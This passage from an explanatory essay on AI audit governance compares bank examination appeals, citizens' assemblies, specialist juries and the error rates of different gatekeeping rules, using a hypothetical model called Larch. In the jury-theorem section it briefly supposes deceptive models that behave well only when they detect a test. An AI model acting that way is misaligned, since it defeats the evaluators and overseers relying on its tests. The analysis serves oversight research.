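In August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC narrowed what examiners may criticise. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that the new standards direct examiners towards material financial risks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* says the aim is to turn their attention away from process and documentation. Critics of the change could cite Silicon Valley Bank, where many of the early findings were about process and examiners working under a narrower standard might have raised fewer of them.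 Supporters could reply that examiners spent a year on governance and planning before they issued a formal finding on interest rates, the bank's most obvious financial danger.

AI developers could let findings pile up in the same way. An evaluator might report that Larch's filters fail too often, receive a plan for improvement, and then report the same failure six months later. One remedy is to attach a deadline and a consequence to each serious finding, and to require a named official to explain any extension in writing.

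### Choices for an AI appeal

An AI appeals panel could copy the FDIC's mix of backgrounds, with one member who has tested models for an outside evaluator and one who has worked for a developer. Such a panel would be harder to staff than the FDIC's. The FDIC rejected a three-year bar on former examiners because it would have left too few candidates, and far fewer people know how to test frontier models than how to examine banks. The FDIC's mix leaves out depositors, and a panel of two kinds of AI specialist would likewise leave out the hospitals.

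Even with a fresh review, the result of an appeal over Larch's 3 failures in 200 attempts would depend on how much confidence the audit rules required. A panel that began with no view about the true failure rate would put the chance that it is below the 2% limit at about 57%. Larch's maker would therefore win if it only had to show that Larch was more likely than not to meet the limit. It would lose if the rules required 95% confidence, and a panel that had to follow existing policy, like the FDIC's, could not lower that requirement.

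The FDIC's refusal to consider later improvements in an appeal would suit AI audits well. A company that has fixed its filters needs a new test rather than an appeal, and keeping the two separate stops the company from using an appeal to negotiate. The FDIC's 180-day timetable, however, would be far too slow.

Suspending a ruling during an appeal is also riskier in AI than in banking. If the FDIC wrongly suspends Alder's lower rating, it can restore the rating later and will often have lost only time. If a reviewer lets the company release Larch during an appeal and the evaluator was right, criminals will already have used the model. Restrictions should therefore stay in force by default, with a fast hearing for a company that can show serious harm from the delay.

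As long as access is voluntary, protection against retaliation would have to cover the evaluators rather than the company they examine. Alder worries about what its examiners will do next year, whereas METR has to worry about whether Anthropic will give it access again. An ombudsman could ask evaluators 60 days after a critical report, and again at the next audit, whether the developer had cut their access or stopped answering questions.

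Removing names from published decisions would protect AI developers less than it protects banks. There are about five leading developers, compared with a thousand banks, so most readers would guess which one had appealed. A panel might as well name the company and redact only the technical secrets.

Bank appeals have the same gap as those under the FRONTIER Act, because only the company can file them. Alder can contest a rating of 3 that should have been a 2. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank could not contest its satisfactory liquidity rating, which they did not even know about. An appeals system for AI audits could let an ombudsman with access to the confidential evidence appeal against a pass. The hospitals could then take their concerns about Larch to someone able to check them.

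## Citizens' panels on AI risk

The 2% limit on Larch's failures is a choice about how much danger to accept, and none of the arrangements described so far put that choice to the public. Bank appeals leave out depositors, and a drug committee has only a representative or two for consumers and patients. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people fill every seat. The organisers pick them by lot, brief them and ask them to agree on recommendations.

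Public bodies and companies have seldom asked people how much AI risk they would accept. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that nobody has published an authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds for severe risk, so developers mostly use their own. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI scored zero for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk.

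In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts disagreed most strongly with the statement that companies alone should set thresholds (-1.43), and they also tended to disagree that governments alone should (-0.42). A parallel consultation was open to anyone, but only 45 people took part, and at least three of them had also answered the expert survey. Open invitations tend to attract people who already follow a subject, which is the main reason for choosing a panel by lot.

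### How an assembly works

1. The organisers invite a large random sample of the population. They then draw members from the volunteers, adjusting the odds so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and similar respects.
2. Members receive a briefing that should cover the main facts and the main disagreements.
3. They question experts and people with a stake in the issue.
4. They discuss what they have heard, mostly in small groups, with facilitators who keep a few people from dominating.
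5. They draft recommendations and vote on them.

A deliberative poll has briefings and discussions similar to an assembly's, but it is mainly meant to measure how participants' opinions change. Researchers survey the participants before and after, and often also survey a control group that does not deliberate. This gives better evidence than an assembly of how discussion affects people's views, though an assembly is better for writing a rule.

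### Forty people in Lausanne

One of the best-documented recent citizens' assemblies on AI took place in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the event.

The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and 40 took part. The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents, and fewer of them were on the political right. The weighted draw partly corrected this, but it could not correct for the roughly 90% who never replied. EPFL suggests that the technical subject put off some people who knew little about AI, and their views may differ from those of the people who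 came.

The assembly considered a very broad question about what people hoped for and feared from AI, and what politicians and society should do about it. On the first day, members set rules for their discussions, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center and talked to two members of parliament. On the second day, they questioned Salathé and another expert, then sorted their concerns into eight groups. They cut these to five two weeks later and spent the last day drafting and voting on proposals.

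The panel made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and an independent audit body to check compliance with ethical and good-practice criteria. Members did not say how strict the criteria should be or how much risk was acceptable. They would have struggled to settle these questions in four days, because they also had to discuss schools, copyright and unemployment.

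In an exit survey of 39 members, the group reported a more favourable view of AI than before, a statistically significant change. The survey had no control group, so it cannot show what caused the change. There is experimental evidence that learning about AI can have this effect. In a deliberative poll with a control group, described in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, people became more supportive of using AI in public decisions after learning about specific uses. But few studies have examined how discussion changes people's views of existential risk, which is partly why *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk.

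The Swiss proposals are not binding. EPFL calls them a working basis for academic and political debate and says it will look for ways to bring them into decision-making.

Other recent panels have had equally little formal power. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on a November 2025 poll of 503 people in the United States and India, which Meta, Microsoft and four other companies joined. Participants were wary of using AI agents for high-stakes medical and financial tasks, but more open to it if a person had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes the exercise as a possible blueprint for further discussion, but contains no promise to adopt any of the findings. In the EU, about 150 randomly selected citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, a subject that included AI, after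 a three-month process. The recommendations will "inform" the Commission's work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

A panel can also consider a much narrower question. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI law. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with a control group for each. A question about Larch would have to be at least this specific.

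### Which decisions about Larch suit a panel

According to an argument from August 2026, assemblies are well suited to deciding in advance what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. On this view, they are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes access to dangerous information. They also should not choose the response to an emergency, though they can help set limits beforehand on what officials may do in one.

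Take the risk threshold first. Few people could say whether 2% is too high without knowing what it would lead to. Suppose specialists expect 10,000 serious attempts a year to use Larch for break-ins, and think that one in 50 of the attempts that get help will shut down a hospital. Stricter filters would also refuse more requests from hospitals' own security staff. The panel might receive this table:

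| Failure limit | Attempts that get help each year | Hospital shutdowns each year | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 10 | 1% |
| 2% | 200 | 4 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 1 | 15% |

Panel members don't need to know how to test AI to choose a row. The weak point is the one-in-50 estimate, which nobody can measure well. The panel could allow for this by setting its limit in shutdowns and leaving specialists to convert that into a failure limit. If the panel accepted four shutdowns a year and the expected number of attempts then doubled, the specialists would lower the failure limit to 1%, and the panel wouldn't need to meet again.

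The panel could also set the burden of proof, which determined whether Larch passed in the original audit. If the company must show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%, it can pass a test of 200 attempts only if there are no failures. The company could run a larger test, but that would delay the release. Specialists can explain this trade-off, and the panel can decide how much delay the extra confidence is worth.

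If criminals shut down three hospitals in a week and Larch is the suspected tool, someone has to read the logs, find out how the attackers got past the filters and decide whether to suspend the model. An assembly like the Swiss one would be too slow, since it took weeks to recruit and then a fortnight to hold four days of meetings. But an earlier panel could have agreed that officials may suspend Larch for up to 14 days after two confirmed attacks, and must then publish their reasons. Officials could then act within hours, under limits that the public had helped to set.

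Afterwards, a panel could ask whether the company released Larch before the test results were in, whether officials exceeded their 14 days, and whether anyone explained the decision to the hospitals. This task depends on technical work more than the August argument implies. If the company says its filters met the limit on the day of release, specialists have to check this before the panel can judge anyone's conduct. Hindsight can also distort the panel's judgment. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same decision as worse when they knew it had turned out badly. Reviewers should therefore hear about the damage only after they have seen what the company and officials knew at the time. They should also be new members, since a panel that had set the limit would be reviewing its own work.

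### What France did with 149 proposals

A panel's influence depends on what officials do with its advice. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is the best-studied case in which officials adopted part of a panel's advice. President Emmanuel Macron announced the convention in 2019 after the Yellow Vests protests, which had begun partly over a carbon tax. Its 150 members had to find socially just ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, parliament or the government.

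Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) observed the proceedings for *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*. Members worked with technical and legal advisers for nine months and approved 149 measures. Macron accepted 146 and rejected a change to the constitution's preamble, a 4% tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. The government then drafted a bill that contained fewer than half of the proposals, according to DW. The government itself estimated that the measures would achieve between half and two-thirds of the required cut. When members met again in February 2021 to rate the government's response out of 10, the average scores were between 2 and 3.

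Later evidence is more favourable to the government. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that 20% of the recommendations had been carried out and another 51% in modified form. The government favoured incentives over regulation and responded more often to detailed proposals. The convention did more than endorse existing plans, since some of its ideas had not previously been part of the political debate.

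Adopting only part of a panel's package of recommendations can undermine it more than the share adopted suggests. A panel might accept a 5% failure limit for Larch on condition that only vetted customers can use it. If the company adopts the limit, drops the vetting and announces that it has followed half of the panel's advice, it has still released Larch on terms the panel never accepted. Panels should therefore state which recommendations depend on each other, and whoever receives them should have to answer each one in writing. Giraudet and colleagues similarly want governments to commit in advance to a follow-up procedure.

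AI companies have consulted the public without making any such commitment. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, reports that in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them, and that this model was less biased in some areas than the standard version. Yet a small internal team wrote the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, with advice from the model and a few outside experts. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

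### Do people accept unwelcome decisions more readily?

Supporters of citizens' panels hope that people will accept a decision they dislike if people like themselves helped to make it. Giraudet and colleagues cite studies from the United States, Canada and Ireland in which panels increased support among the wider public. People may trust the members as representative, or rely on their verdict when they have no time to study the issue. In two of three Irish referendums that followed citizens' assemblies, voters chose what the assembly had recommended. The French convention won little public support, and its members voted against putting most of their measures to a referendum.

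People who support citizens' panels in general may not accept a panel's decision when it goes against them. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues ran many experiments and found that acceptance depended far more on whether people liked the outcome than on how the decision was made. A fair procedure increased acceptance, but not enough to make up for an outcome people disliked.

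A panel can also reduce political support. In *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested this on 3,102 people in Belgium. Compared with a decision by elected representatives alone, involving a panel tended to raise political support when the government adopted all of the panel's recommendations and to lower it when the government adopted none.

These experiments did not concern AI, and reading about an imaginary decision is very different from losing a hospital's network. Still, they suggest that a panel would do little to help Larch's maker accept a limit that kept the model off the market, or to help a hospital accept a limit that let in its attackers. They also suggest that a company that doesn't intend to follow a panel's advice would do better not to ask for it.

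### Briefings, secrets and cost

Whoever writes the briefing can influence the result. Salathé helped organise the Swiss assembly and gave its main briefings. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject may not notice what a lecturer has left out. In France, the governance committee built the agenda around energy demand, which left nuclear power largely undiscussed. The French members still had some control, since they kept the carbon tax off the agenda against the wishes of some organisers. Their advisers gave them only rough estimates of each measure's effect on emissions, a few days before the final vote.

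One safeguard is having opponents check the material. For the 503-person poll, academics and civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed the briefing for balance. For Larch, the company and the hospital association could each add a page to the briefing and call a witness. Members could also ask for experts neither side had proposed.

A panel that sets a threshold before an audit can work from estimates like those in the table and needs no company secrets, but a panel that reviews the company's conduct afterwards may need internal messages and test records. Members could sign confidentiality agreements, but 40 people are more likely to leak than six embedded evaluators. In American criminal courts, a judge can let the government replace a classified document with a summary if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. An independent official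 could check summaries for a citizens' panel in a similar way, though members would have to trust that official.

Dangerous information is easier to leave out. A panel deciding whether three failures are too many needs to know how many prompts got past Larch's filters, how much skill they took and what an attacker could have done next, but it doesn't need the exact prompts.

The French convention cost €6.7 million, or about €45,000 per member, against an original budget of €4.5 million. Its budget was nearly ten times that of Britain's climate assembly, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), so the French figure is closer to an upper limit than a typical cost. Even a tenth of it would be far too much to spend on every new version of Larch. A single panel could set limits for a whole class of models and meet again when the models' abilities changed.

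### Speed and responsibility

Developers may release several models in the time it takes to recruit an assembly. Landemore therefore proposes working at three speeds. AI models would first consult very large numbers of people online and produce a draft within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions, and national and global assemblies would revise or replace it if time allowed. Landemore accepts that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, because its participants may be unrepresentative and AI models can flatten moral differences. The companies that built the models would also control the first summary of what the public thinks of them.

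A standing panel avoids repeated recruitment. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. The council would choose three "constitutions" (documents that set out how a model should behave) from submissions by developers, researchers and the public. A federal technical agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would analyse the submissions, evaluate models trained on the constitutions and call for a review if new model abilities made a constitution inadequate. Developers could ignore the council's choices, but would lose access to federal contracts.

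Under this arrangement, citizens decide questions of values, specialists handle measurement, and companies have a financial reason to comply. But government and industry experts would compile the training materials, so the council could come to see AI much as those experts do. The arrangement could also work for risk thresholds, with a council choosing Larch's limit and an agency testing for it.

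The hardest objection is that voters cannot remove panel members if the result is bad. If a panel accepts four hospital shutdowns a year and 40 occur, the panel will already have disbanded. Some democratic theorists also object that assemblies bypass everyone who was not selected by lottery. Both problems are smaller if the panel only advises, and an elected minister or an agency adopts the limit, publishes reasons and answers for the result. Officials might still blame the panel, but they would have signed the decision. They could also adopt only the recommendations they liked, as the French government did.

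### Juries of specialists

A jury is an older kind of citizens' panel, and its decisions are binding, unlike those of most assemblies. In *Use Specialized Juries in AI Litigation*, published in The Regulatory Review, Frazier also proposes a compromise between lay and expert judgment for lawsuits over AI. Courts would fill "blue ribbon" juries with people who have relevant knowledge. Frazier argues that ordinary jurors may be unable to follow evidence that even AI researchers find difficult.

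Special juries have a long history. A jury of cooks and fishmongers tried a seller of bad food in 1394, and Louisiana used juries of merchants until 1846. Under a Delaware law of 1987, a judge can still order a special jury in a complex civil case if either side asks for one. Frazier also relies on a 1980 ruling in which a federal appeals court held that a case can be too complex for a jury to decide rationally. The court said complexity depends on the size of the case, the difficulty of its concepts and how hard it is to separate the issues. Frazier expects many AI cases to qualify as too complex.

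However, that ruling allows a judge to decide the case alone and does not provide for expert jurors. Since 1968, federal law has required federal courts to draw juries at random from a fair cross-section of the community, so Congress would probably have to change the law before they could use specialists. Delaware's state courts are a more promising place to start.

If a hospital sued Larch's maker there, jurors who understood testing could see why three failures in 200 attempts might be consistent with a true failure rate of 4%. They would have no such advantage in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care, which is partly a judgment about what a community should expect. Many qualified jurors would also have worked for AI companies or hope to, and a jury drawn from them could be too forgiving of the industry's usual practices.

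A court could instead keep an ordinary jury and separate the questions. Federal judges can already ask jurors for a written finding on each disputed fact. After hearing from both sides' experts, the jurors might first decide how often the filters failed, and then whether a careful company would have released the model. If they got the failure rate wrong, the company could challenge that finding on appeal without reopening the question of how much risk hospitals should have to bear.

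## How different splits change the rate of error

Adding a citizens' panel, a board or an appeals body to an audit changes how many unsafe models get through and how many safe ones stay off the market. In an invented example, specialist evaluators audit 100 models, 10 of which are unsafe because they exceed a preset risk threshold. The specialists fail 8 of the 10 unsafe models and 9 of the 90 safe ones, so on their own they make 2 false passes and 9 false fails.

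### Adding a second gatekeeper

In the next case, a panel also judges every model separately. It fails 60% of the unsafe models and 20% of the safe ones, so it is less accurate than the specialists on both. We assume for now that its mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

If either body can block a release, an unsafe model is released only when both miss it. The specialists miss 20% of unsafe models and the panel misses 40%, so both miss 8% (0.2 × 0.4), or 0.8 of the 10 unsafe models on average. But a safe model has to pass both bodies, which happens 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). The other 28% of safe models, 25.2 of the 90 on average, are blocked.

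If both bodies must agree to block a model, they stop 48% of the unsafe models (0.8 × 0.6) and let 5.2 of the 10 through. They wrongly stop only 2% of the safe ones (0.1 × 0.2), or 1.8 of the 90.

| Who can block a release | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 2 | 9 |
| Either body | 0.8 | 25.2 |
| Only both together | 5.2 | 1.8 |

Which rule is best depends on how much more harm a false pass does than a false fail. Compared with the specialists alone, letting either body block a model prevents 1.2 false passes but causes 16.2 extra false fails, so it is worthwhile only if a false pass does more than 13.5 times as much harm (16.2 ÷ 1.2). Requiring both bodies to agree before blocking prevents 7.2 false fails but causes 3.2 extra false passes, so it is worthwhile only if a false pass does less than 2.25 times as much harm. Between those two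 ratios, adding the panel increases total harm under either rule. Like the risk threshold, the relative harm of the two errors is mainly a matter of values, so a wider decision-maker could improve the audit by setting this ratio, even without voting on any model.

The answer also depends on how common unsafe models are. If only 1 in 100 were unsafe, a false pass would have to be about 150 times as harmful as a false fail to justify letting either body block a model on its own.

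### Who may appeal, and how the reviewer decides

An appeals body could replace the panel. If only developers may appeal and they contest every failure, the body reviews 17 models, 8 unsafe and 9 safe.

In a fresh review that is right 75% of the time, the reviewer wrongly releases 2 of the 8 unsafe models. The specialists had already missed 2 others, so 4 unsafe models pass. The reviewer also releases 6.75 of the 9 safe models, leaving 2.25 false fails.

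A deferential reviewer changes fewer rulings. Suppose it overturns half of the wrong rulings and 5% of the right ones. It releases 0.4 of the 8 unsafe models, which raises the false passes to 2.4. It also releases 4.5 of the 9 safe models, which leaves 4.5 false fails.

Neither kind of review can bring the number of false passes below two, because developers don't appeal against a pass. Even a reviewer who made no mistakes would leave those two models on the market, and one who wrongly overturned a fail would add to them.

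If hospitals and other outsiders can appeal too, and they contest all 83 passes before a deferential reviewer, the reviewer blocks one of the two unsafe models that the specialists missed. The other still passes, as do the 0.4 wrongly released on developers' appeals, for a total of 1.4 unsafe models. But the reviewer also overturns 5% of the 81 correct passes, or 4.05. Together with the 4.5 failures it wrongly upheld, that makes 8.55 false fails.

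| Appeals | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 9 |
| By developers, fresh review | 4 | 2.25 |
| By developers, deferential review | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| By developers and outsiders, deferential review | 1.4 | 8.55 |

Of the arrangements so far, only the last reduces both kinds of error compared with the specialists alone, but it takes 100 appeals. Outsiders would do better to choose which passes to contest. If they contested both unsafe passes and only 10 of the safe ones, there would be 29 appeals, and the errors would be 1.4 and 5. But they would need to see some of the evidence to choose that well.

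Fresh review of every ruling would increase both kinds of error here, because the reviewer, who is right 75% of the time, would replace specialists who correctly judge 80% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. There would be 2.5 false passes and 22.5 false fails.

Real appeals would probably change less than these figures suggest. Banks seldom appeal their examiners' decisions and seldom win when they do. If developers contested only half of their failures, their appeals would have half the effect. A reviewer who deferred as much as bank regulators seem to might also overturn far fewer than half of the wrong rulings.

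### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual mathematical argument for giving a decision to a group comes from the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. If each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others, then a larger group is more reliable than a smaller one, and the chance of a correct majority approaches 100% as the group grows.

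If five judges are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right about 84% of the time. There are 10 ways to choose three judges from five, so the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 31%. The chance that exactly four are right is 36%, and the chance that all five are right is 17%. The 84% is the sum of these three chances.

By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than the individual members when they are usually wrong. If each of the five is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 41% of the time. With 101 such judges, it would be right about 16% of the time. A large panel is therefore a bad way to answer a technical question that most people get wrong.

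The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. Larch has a true failure rate whether or not anyone knows it. People disagree about whether a limit of 2% can be correct in the same sense, so the theorem gives no straightforward reason to think that a bigger citizens' panel would choose a more accurate limit.

Independence is the hardest condition to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a secret ballot doesn't ensure it. Voters who never speak to each other may still have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods, and if the evidence misleads one of them, it will probably mislead the others.

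Suppose 80% of models are straightforward, and each judge is right on 80% of them. The other 20% are deceptive, perhaps because they behave well only when they detect a test, and each judge is right on 30% of them. Each judge is therefore right on 70% of all models. A majority of five judges is right on about 94% of the straightforward models but only 16% of the deceptive ones, or 79% overall. Five judges with the same accuracy but independent errors would have reached 84%, so shared errors remove more than a third of the gain from using five judges instead of one.

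Adding judges then does little. A huge panel would get every straightforward model right and every deceptive one wrong, so its accuracy could never exceed 80%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) similarly prove, in a revised jury theorem with more defensible assumptions than Condorcet's, that large groups are better than small ones but still fallible. A test that Larch could not recognise might reduce errors more than another 50 judges would.

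A second gatekeeper can also be useless if it shares the first one's errors. Suppose the earlier panel, which fails 6 of the 10 unsafe models and 18 of the 90 safe ones, reads the specialists' report and misses every unsafe model they missed. The 6 unsafe models it fails are then all among the 8 that the specialists fail. Suppose too that the 18 safe models it wrongly fails include all 9 that the specialists wrongly fail.

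| Who can block a release | Errors unrelated: false passes, false fails | Errors overlap: false passes, false fails |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 2, 9 | 2, 9 |
| Either body | 0.8, 25.2 | 2, 18 |
| Only both together | 5.2, 1.8 | 4, 9 |

The panel is as accurate as before, but adding it now only increases errors. If either body can block a model, adding the panel catches no more unsafe models and blocks 9 more safe ones. If both must agree to block a model, adding the panel lets through 2 more unsafe models and no more safe ones.

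### AI judges that share mistakes

Evaluators already use AI models to read more evidence than people can, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face attack. Recent experiments suggest that different models' votes are far from independent, so asking several models and counting their votes may catch fewer errors than expected.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten AI judges, made by giving five openly available models two different prompts each. The judges picked the better of two responses in 1,133 pairs with trusted answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means they always erred together. (In the example with deceptive models, it is 0.19.) A standard formula converts this correlation into an effective number of judges: 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. This number measures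 how much independent information the votes contain, and does not mean that three or four judges could replace all ten.

More capable judges shared more of their errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right about 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Competence still matters more than independence. On a set of 400 pairs, adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. The majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, although their effective number was only 1.4.

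*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an even larger loss with nine models from seven families. In one test, the models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Independent judges with the same error rates would have produced a correct majority about 94% of the time. The models' majority was correct 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered little of the loss.

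In Kohli's tests, the "correct" answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. This is a reasonable standard for the meaning of ordinary sentences, but it measures agreement with people. AI safety auditors have to establish facts about a model that a hundred people could all get wrong.

### What judges and juries agree on

Criminal trials offer the best-known comparison between a trained decision-maker and a lay panel. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided more than 3,500 cases they had heard with a jury. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) partly repeated the study with more than 300 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. The researchers asked the judges to record their own verdict before they heard the jury's.

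Judge and jury agreed in 80% of the older cases and 77% of the newer ones, excluding hung juries. Since both usually convict, they would have agreed 62% of the time by chance. In 17.6% of the newer cases, the jury acquitted when the judge would have convicted, and in 5.5% the jury convicted when the judge would have acquitted.

Eisenberg and colleagues found little evidence that complicated facts or law explained the disagreements. Judges seemed to need less proof than juries to convict. If the same is true of AI audits, specialists and a lay panel might understand the evidence on Larch equally well and still disagree about how much is enough to fail the model. More technical training for the panel would not resolve that disagreement.

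Agreement between judge and jury limits their accuracy only under further assumptions, as Spencer (2006) works out in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*. Suppose each is right with probability p and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is p² + (1 − p)². A rate of 77% gives p = 87%, and a rate of 80% gives p = 89%. The equation also has a second solution, p = 13% or 11% respectively, which the agreement rate alone cannot rule out. Spencer uses the higher solution and treats it as an upper estimate.

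The true figure is probably lower, because judge and jury hear the same witnesses. If shared evidence accounts for 6.5 percentage points of the agreement in the newer cases, the jury's estimated accuracy falls from 87% to 82%. If it accounts for 13.7 points, accuracy falls to 76%. The same caution applies to the FDA's agreement with its advisers.

Spencer also used judges' and jurors' ratings of the evidence to estimate each kind of error separately.

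| | Judge | Jury |
|---|---|---|
| Convicts a defendant who is not guilty | 37% | 25% |
| Acquits a defendant who is guilty | 2% | 14% |
| Is right overall | 88% | 83% |

These estimates come from a statistical model of 290 trials, and the margins of error are wide. The four places were not a representative sample, and the judges knew their verdicts would have no effect. Still, the estimates show how a small difference in overall accuracy can hide a large difference in the type of error. If convicting is like failing a model, the judges resemble a strict evaluator who misses almost no dangerous models but blocks many safe ones, while the juries resemble a more lenient evaluator.

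### TASTE and expert agreement on safety research

A trial concerns something that has already happened, while some judgments in AI safety concern how well an untried method would work. Experienced researchers often disagree about these judgments, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often. TASTE tests whether AI models can tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

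Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers rated each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

| Comparisons included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
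| All, after discussion | 49% |
| After discussion, strong confidence only | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final test | 77% |

Choosing at random would give 50%. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which rose only among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores and limited how often a proposal could appear. The 77% therefore describes comparisons in which one researcher saw a clear winner. It is also an estimate, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored, agreement was 83%.

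Under Spencer's formula, 77% agreement would imply that each researcher was right 87% of the time, and 53% agreement would imply 62%. But nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which produced better research, so the labels are preferences, and some of the comparisons may have no right answer. The researchers also came from only two AI safety organisations and may have learned the same tastes, which would raise their agreement without making them more accurate.

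Recordings of the discussions suggest why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone did not know about relevant earlier work. More time or better briefing could fix those problems. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, which an experiment might settle. In 21%, they disagreed in a way no experiment would settle, because they gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality, or combined them differently.

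The researchers had 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the resources were too limited for a considered opinion. An evaluator who spent weeks on Larch should do better. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on one expert's opinion of whether an untested safeguard will work. AI models were no substitute, because the best one tested in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.

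### AI specialists and generalist forecasters

Forecasts can be checked against what happened, so they provide evidence about accuracy as well as agreement. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. They included specialists in fields such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons, and superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then.

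Overall, specialists working in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, and would have placed at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. This suggests that untrained people may estimate technical risks poorly, although members of a citizens' panel would hear from experts first.

The specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI. Four questions covered progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, including when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, they had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. For the Olympiad gold, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

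This is some evidence for giving AI questions to AI specialists, but it is weaker than four separate successes would be, because all four outcomes reflected AI improving faster than most people expected. Anyone who expected fast progress would have done well on every question. Both groups also underestimated the pace, though the specialists did so by less.

The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median cancels errors in opposite directions but cannot correct an error that nearly everyone shares, such as underestimating AI.

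The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-run risks. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act might have to decide whether Larch carries a 1% or a 0.5% chance of disaster. If two specialists with equally good short-term records gave those two estimates, the verifier could not tell from their records which one to believe.
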